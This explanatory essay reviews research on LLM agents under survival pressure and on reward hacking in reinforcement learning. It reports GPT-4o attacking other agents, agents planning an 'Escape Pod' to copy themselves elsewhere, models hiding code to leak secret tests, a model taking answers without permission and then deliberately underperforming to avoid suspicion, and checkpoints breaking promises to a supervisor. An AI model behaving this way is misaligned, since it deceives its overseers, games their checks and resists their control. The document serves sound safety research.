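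In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Waiting used one unit per step. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials.

Scarcity had also made the agents in the Gathering game more aggressive, but those agents had learned to fire because it brought them more apples. GPT-4o had never played this game, so it must already have had the tendency to attack. The tendency also depended on wording. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent when the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game".

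Masumori and Ikegami take this drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked less when it had reason to think the danger wasn't real. But the sentence didn't change the energy, the food or the risk of death, and the drop could equally mean that the original wording had prompted GPT-4o to act out a desperate kind of story. The sample also seems small, since every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o went from attacking in five trials to attacking in one, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

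In a second test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a poisoned area and warned that anyone who stepped on the poison would soon die. GPT-4o went for the treasure in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went every time, even when the path was poisoned. Self-preservation is one possible explanation for why some agents held back. They may also have been trying to do the task sensibly, since an agent that dies on the way can't collect any treasure.

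Neither test shows how behaviour changes as resources become scarcer, because the two-agent trials had no version with plenty of food. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) is better designed to show this because it includes scarce, moderate and abundant supplies.

### Agents that had to earn their keep

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea outside simulation. They gave six agents internet access, lasting memories and a budget that paid for every call to a language model. An agent that used up its budget counted as dead. The agents had no assigned task. The published account covers about twelve weeks.

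The pressure did affect the agents' behavior. Early on, the software woke one agent every five minutes, and it used most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. In its logs from this time, the agent described how, at each waking, a self without memories read its predecessor's diary and pieced "me" together again. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description around a greeting to the next self to wake up. The agents also became more careful with strangers after one of them ran a command using a key from an unsolicited email. Together they designed an "Escape Pod", a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the group had confirmed that its host computer was dead.

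The budget shouldn't get credit for all of this, because the researchers also changed what they told the agents. The software's original instructions told agents not to pursue self-preservation, and the researchers removed that clause in late April. They also began telling the agents that they were artificial life. The agents started many more activities of their own afterwards, and Masumori and colleagues accept that they can't separate emergence from the effect of the new description. The agents could also find out that they were part of an experiment on artificial life, and sometimes discussed it.

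The threat of death did not make the agents good at staying alive. Each started with $600, and none earned enough to keep going, so the researchers began paying them $15 a day. The first income any agent earned itself was $5, equal to eight hours of that payment, when a stranger bought sami's book of essays. Part of the problem was outside the agents' control, since phone checks and similar barriers keep them out of most paid work. But Masumori and colleagues also observe that a model that solves assigned problems well is much weaker at finding the problems it needs to solve to survive.

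Some behaviour goes against self-preservation. In Emergence World, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, and its diary described this as the only act left that "preserves coherence". Mira's vote is evidence against a survival instinct if false pleas for credits are evidence for one. Both may instead be what a character would do in a story.

### Records that outlast the agents

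Persistence may matter more than the threat of death for agents whose weights never change. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a grid world where agents need scarce energy, have limited lifespans and can reproduce. They can also write texts, called artifacts, which later agents can read and modify even after the writers die. *TerraLingua* points out that a population of fixed models can't become more complex through changes inside the models, so any lasting progress has to build up in the environment.

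The researchers report cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government and families of artifacts that branch as agents revise earlier ones. They conclude that lasting artifacts support cultural complexity. Most of the earlier worlds lacked this kind of persistence. A newcomer in TerraLingua can inherit instructions, while one in Neural MMO inherits little beyond its rivals' positions and some bare ground.

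### Emergence or retrieval

All these results face the objection that the language models may be continuing a familiar kind of text rather than working out what to do in their situation. Their training text includes many stories about starvation, betrayal, new settlements and machines that resist being switched off, and a model may draw on these when it attacks a neighbour or drafts a constitution. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a "thin line between emergence and retrieval" in Project Sid, where up to 1,000 agents in Minecraft became farmers, miners and guards and adopted taxes. The agents' training text probably describes all of these at length.

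*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) attributes the reflective behaviour of idle agents to patterns in human writing rather than to self-awareness. Masumori and Ikegami also think that models absorb survival habits from human text, but they describe the result as a survival instinct. Both accounts trace the tendency to training, and it remains an open question whether an agent applies it according to what is actually at stake.

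Watching a simulation can't settle this because, as *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) argues, a pattern doesn't identify the rule that produced it. The paper proposes changing the suspected cause, measuring the effect, and checking that the effect holds across different models and wordings.

The test for self-preservation would vary the wording and the consequences separately. In one version, agents have "energy", can "attack" and will "die". In the other, they have a counter, can move points from another agent's counter to their own, and leave the simulation when theirs reaches zero. Each version would also have a variant in which reaching zero carries no penalty, because the agent returns at once with a full supply, and the instructions make this clear.

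| | Zero ends the agent's run | Zero costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Survival wording | Both explanations predict attacks | Only retrieval predicts attacks |
| Neutral wording | Only a response to the stakes predicts attacks | Neither predicts attacks |

Masumori and Ikegami tried other wordings, such as "attack and eliminate", and found similar behaviour, but those phrases are just as dramatic as the original. Their game sentence was closer to a real test because it changed the framing and kept the consequences. GPT-4o's response to it favours the retrieval explanation, at least for that model. A real experiment would probably give mixed results, since a model might recognise a survival story even in neutral words.

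A simpler version of the same test would give every agent in Emergence World unlimited energy and credits and change nothing else. If the Gemini agents still committed hundreds of crimes, scarcity could not be the main cause. Thefts were a small share of the crimes in the mixed world, which suggests that the crimes would continue.

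## Training language models on many resettable tasks

The models in Emergence World and ASIWorld were trained in settings very different from those worlds. After learning from text, a language model gets most of its practice in acting from tasks that start fresh, end with a score and are then discarded. Agents trained this way are among the most capable so far, so they are a serious counterexample to the claim that agents need stakes and persistence.

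### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose a library's lending program wrongly charges a late fee for books that come back on the due date. A training task built around this bug might run as follows:

1. The training program creates a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that holds the library's code and some ordinary programming tools.
2. The model reads an instruction to fix the late fees. It opens files, edits them and runs the program, perhaps over a hundred or more actions.
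3. When the model stops, a grader runs twelve tests that the model has not seen. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
4. The training program deletes the sandbox and adjusts the model's weights.

The model usually attempts the same task several times, each time in a separate copy of the sandbox. If three of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.375. Each success then counts as 0.625 better than expected and each failure as 0.375 worse. The update makes the choices in the successful attempts more probable, and training discards everything else about the attempts.

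This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because a program can check the result. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, it has worked best in areas such as coding and mathematics, where it is clear what should earn a reward.

Developers now train language models on resettable tasks at a large scale. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) puts the number of environments at about a million. Reflection's model Beam made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. Reinforcement learning took about 5 percent as much processor time as learning from text for DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, and over 1.7 times as much for Beam in October 2026.

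The library task has stakes in the broad sense, because the model misses a point if it fails. It also has some persistence, because a file the model deletes stays deleted until the attempt ends. But nothing that happens after the grader runs can affect the reward. Tidy code, like berries left on a bush, benefits only an agent that has to come back. A model that fixes the late fees with a tangle of special cases still gets the full point, even though next month's changes will be harder to make.

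### What these agents can do

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

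The gains are largest on tasks that can be graded reliably. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check. However, METR reports improvement on hard-to-score tasks too.

Someone who holds the strong claim can reply that these models were first trained on text by people who could lose jobs, friends and their lives in a world that never reset. The models may have absorbed strategies those people had learned from living with stakes and persistence, and reinforcement learning may only make those strategies more frequent.

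Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested the second part of this reply in a world small enough to inspect completely. They first trained a network on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. Then they rewarded it only for correct final answers, and it learned to solve problems they had held back from training. AlphaZero is also relevant because it discovered its strategies without human games to copy.

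The first part of the reply is harder to dismiss, because nobody has trained a comparable agent without human text. But accepting it means giving up most of the strong claim, because if an agent can learn from a written record of other people's losses, it doesn't need to have anything of its own to lose.

### When the grader rewards the wrong thing

The library's grader checks only whether twelve tests pass. A model could guess the dates in the tests and write code that gives the right fee only on those dates. It would still earn the full point, and the update would make this kind of trick more likely. This is reward hacking, like the hide-and-seek agents' physics exploits.

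*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the problem in terms of how often each action earns a reward in each situation. If a sandbox's scorer checks only whether the task is complete, completing it earns the reward in every situation, including those where a person watching would have objected, for instance because the model had to read someone's private files to finish.

Some hacks are crude, such as when a model learns to mark difficult tests as "skip" without reasoning about how its work will be scored. Others take more planning. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

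The more elaborate cases suggest reward-seeking, a broader tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that. A reward-seeking model need not cheat. If the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, its behavior is indistinguishable from that of a model trying to help the user.

### Giving a model conflicting beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how much its behaviour changed. "Belief" here means only that the model answers and acts as if a statement were true.

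They began with harmless matters of style in the programming language Python. A programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a shorter form called a comprehension, and neither is wrong. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards comprehensions and users who prefer loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure, called the grader gap, is

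grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them and users don't want them) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't reward them)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The method needs the preferences of graders and users to conflict, because a model that learned only that graders reward comprehensions might conclude that users like them too, and write them to be helpful.

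Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models tend to recognise such statements as a test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code the user would prefer. They also limited the documents to what each party rewards, leaving out how AI models respond, so that the copies could not just imitate a described behaviour.

The researchers then applied the method to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The checkpoints came from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones, although the size of the trend varied from test to test. Results for conflicts between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed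 little, so the increase in sensitivity was specific to the grader.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish its task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

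| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 percent is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it was given any of the documents. Documents describing graders who reward finishing therefore changed little, while documents describing graders who reward honesty led it to keep its promise nearly every time. Keeping the promise is good behaviour, but it depended on what the model had been told graders reward.

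### How far the o3 result goes

The method seems to measure what it should. Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please.

They also tested the effect of training a model to cheat, using another version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to hack its tests. Højmark and colleagues gave copies of this version and of the unmodified model the same conflicting documents about comprehensions and loops. The average grader gap was 33 points in the unmodified model and 86 points in the one trained to hack. The choice between a comprehension and a loop has nothing to do with cheating, so training on one kind of reward hack made the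 model more responsive to the grader in general. A version of the Kimi K2.5 model that Redwood had also trained to hack changed much less, which Højmark and colleagues say matches Redwood's view of how strongly that model had taken up hacking.

The trend over training is less certain, because it comes from a single run of one company's model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too few kinds of task, for the tendency to develop, or the o3 run may have been unusual.

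Reading a model's reasoning would not have been a good substitute for this method. In separate tests of reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in almost the same share of cases, between 30 and 32 percent, although they behaved very differently in the promise experiment.

### Why a trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a general account of such changes. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be any tendency that shows up in some of a model's attempts, such as looking for the grader's files.

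The basic pressure resembles natural selection. If p is the share of attempts that show the trait, a simple version is

change in p = step size × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

This formula is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing variants in a population. A trait spreads if attempts that show it earn more reward than attempts that don't, even if it only tends to accompany success without contributing to it. A rare trait spreads slowly at first, because training can reinforce only what the model already does. With a step size of 1 and a reward difference of 0.2, a trait in 10 percent of attempts gains about 1.8 percentage points in one update, while a trait in 0.1 percent of attempts gains about 0.02.

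*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation of this form for language models trained with verifiable rewards. An extra term measures how much an update on one answer changes the probability of other answers, including answers to other problems. Because of this effect, training can make a model stop using a strategy that gives correct answers but works on fewer problems than other strategies.

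The same overlap leads van der Weij and colleagues to predict that if developers spread a fixed amount of computing over more varied tasks, training will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks were diverse enough.

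### An example with two strategies

Suppose, for example, that a model can approach each kind of task in two ways. The first is a habit that works only for that kind of task, such as trying the dates on either side of a deadline, and earns an average reward of 1. The second is to work out what the grader probably checks and produce that. This earns an average of only 0.8 but works for every kind of task.

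At the start, the model is 1,000 times more likely to use the local habit. Training lasts 12 rounds in total, divided equally among the kinds of task. Each round adds a strategy's reward to its score, and the odds between the two strategies change by a factor of e raised to the difference in their scores. This is the replicator equation written in terms of odds. What the model learns about guessing the grader carries over to every kind of task, while each habit improves only through practice on its own kind. With N kinds of task, the final odds of guessing the grader are

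1/1,000 × e^(12 × 0.8 − 12/N)

| Kinds of task | Rounds for each habit | Rounds for guessing the grader | Final share of guessing the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 42% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 84% |

The local habit gets more reward on every kind of task, but when there are many kinds it ends up less common than guessing the grader, because the model gets too little practice at each one. This result depends heavily on what carries over from one kind of task to another. If learning to guess the grader in one kind didn't help with the others, guessing the grader would have a share of only 0.08 percent with twelve kinds. In real training, the skill presumably carries over in part.

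This pressure favours any strategy that works widely, and most of those are useful. AdA probably learned to try out combinations of objects in much the same way, across its billions of tasks. Doing what the user wants is also a general strategy. If graders were always right, it would get as much reward as guessing what the grader checks, so the reward would not favour either.

Selection also does not favour a single motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related motives just as seriously, and that these motives carry different risks. For example, a model might satisfy its grader only to avoid being changed. Training that rewards behaviour alone would reinforce this motive too, but such a model would have no reason to behave well once graders could no longer affect it.

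### Better graders and better starting points

More accurate graders slow the spread of reward-seeking, but as long as it has any advantage, enough training will cancel the improvement. Suppose the user's wishes and the grader's reward agree in 90 percent of training rounds, and only a reward-seeking strategy earns the point in the other 10 percent. Reward-seeking then gains 0.1 points per round over doing what the user wants. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, it catches up after about 69 rounds. If developers reduce the errors to 2 percent, it takes about 345 rounds. Better graders would stop the spread only if errors became so rare that guessing what the grader checks was no longer worth the effort.

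Developers can also reward good conduct directly. OpenAI built a set of realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction under pressure, and included a small amount of this material in reinforcement learning. The resulting model outperformed one trained with the same amount of computing on more than 80 percent of over 50 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour. This is good evidence that graded exercises can teach more than task completion, but weaker evidence about motives, because a reward-seeking model that recognised such tests would also do well on them.

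Developers can also change the model before reinforcement learning begins, an approach the research group Geodesic studies with its own toy model. In the example with two strategies and twelve kinds of task, lowering the initial odds of guessing the grader from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million cuts that strategy's final share from 84 percent to about 0.5 percent. But if developers then double both the number of rounds and the number of kinds of task, the share rises to 99 percent. Developers may therefore need a better starting model as training grows.

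Other proposals accept that some hacking will happen and try to limit the damage. Earlier studies found that models trained on open reward hacking misbehaved more in unrelated situations. One response, inoculation prompting, is to instruct the model to hack during training, so that it isn't disobeying anyone when it cheats. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* goes further and proposes giving the model a harmless form of reward-seeking, in the hope that flawed training will reinforce it rather than develop more dangerous motives.

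### Longer tasks and real consequences

Longer tasks would restore some of the persistence that short ones lack. In the library example, the model could maintain the lending program through twenty requests for changes, with a reward for each. If its first fix were a tangle of special cases, later requests would be harder to complete. The model would therefore have a reason to write tidy code even if no grader checked for it, provided the discount factor gave later rewards enough weight.

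Longer tasks may also make a model's motives harder to identify. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research argues that today's models mostly seek reward and are not secretly pursuing lasting goals of their own. But Schoen says a model with a real long-term goal could behave the same way, and expects this to become the central problem as developers train on much longer tasks. An agent that has practised planning over weeks is also better equipped to pursue an unwanted goal for that long.

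The remaining option is to let real consequences provide the reward, as Silver and Sutton recommend. Dodgson and colleagues (January 2026) took a step in this direction by training only on behaviour that gained a scarce resource. Something similar already happens when a customer gives the next job to whichever AI agent completed the last one (an example from *Alignment by Socialization*). A customer can catch failures that twelve tests would miss, such as fees that go wrong three months later. But the customer may also be satisfied by work that only looks finished, and a model would then learn to produce such work.

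Giving an agent needs of its own does not remove the problem either. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which small agents had a reward based on bodily needs, similar to Keramati and Gutkin's, and could reset those needs with a low-effort action. The agents learned to keep repeating that action and stopped solving their task, although solving it would have earned them more reward.
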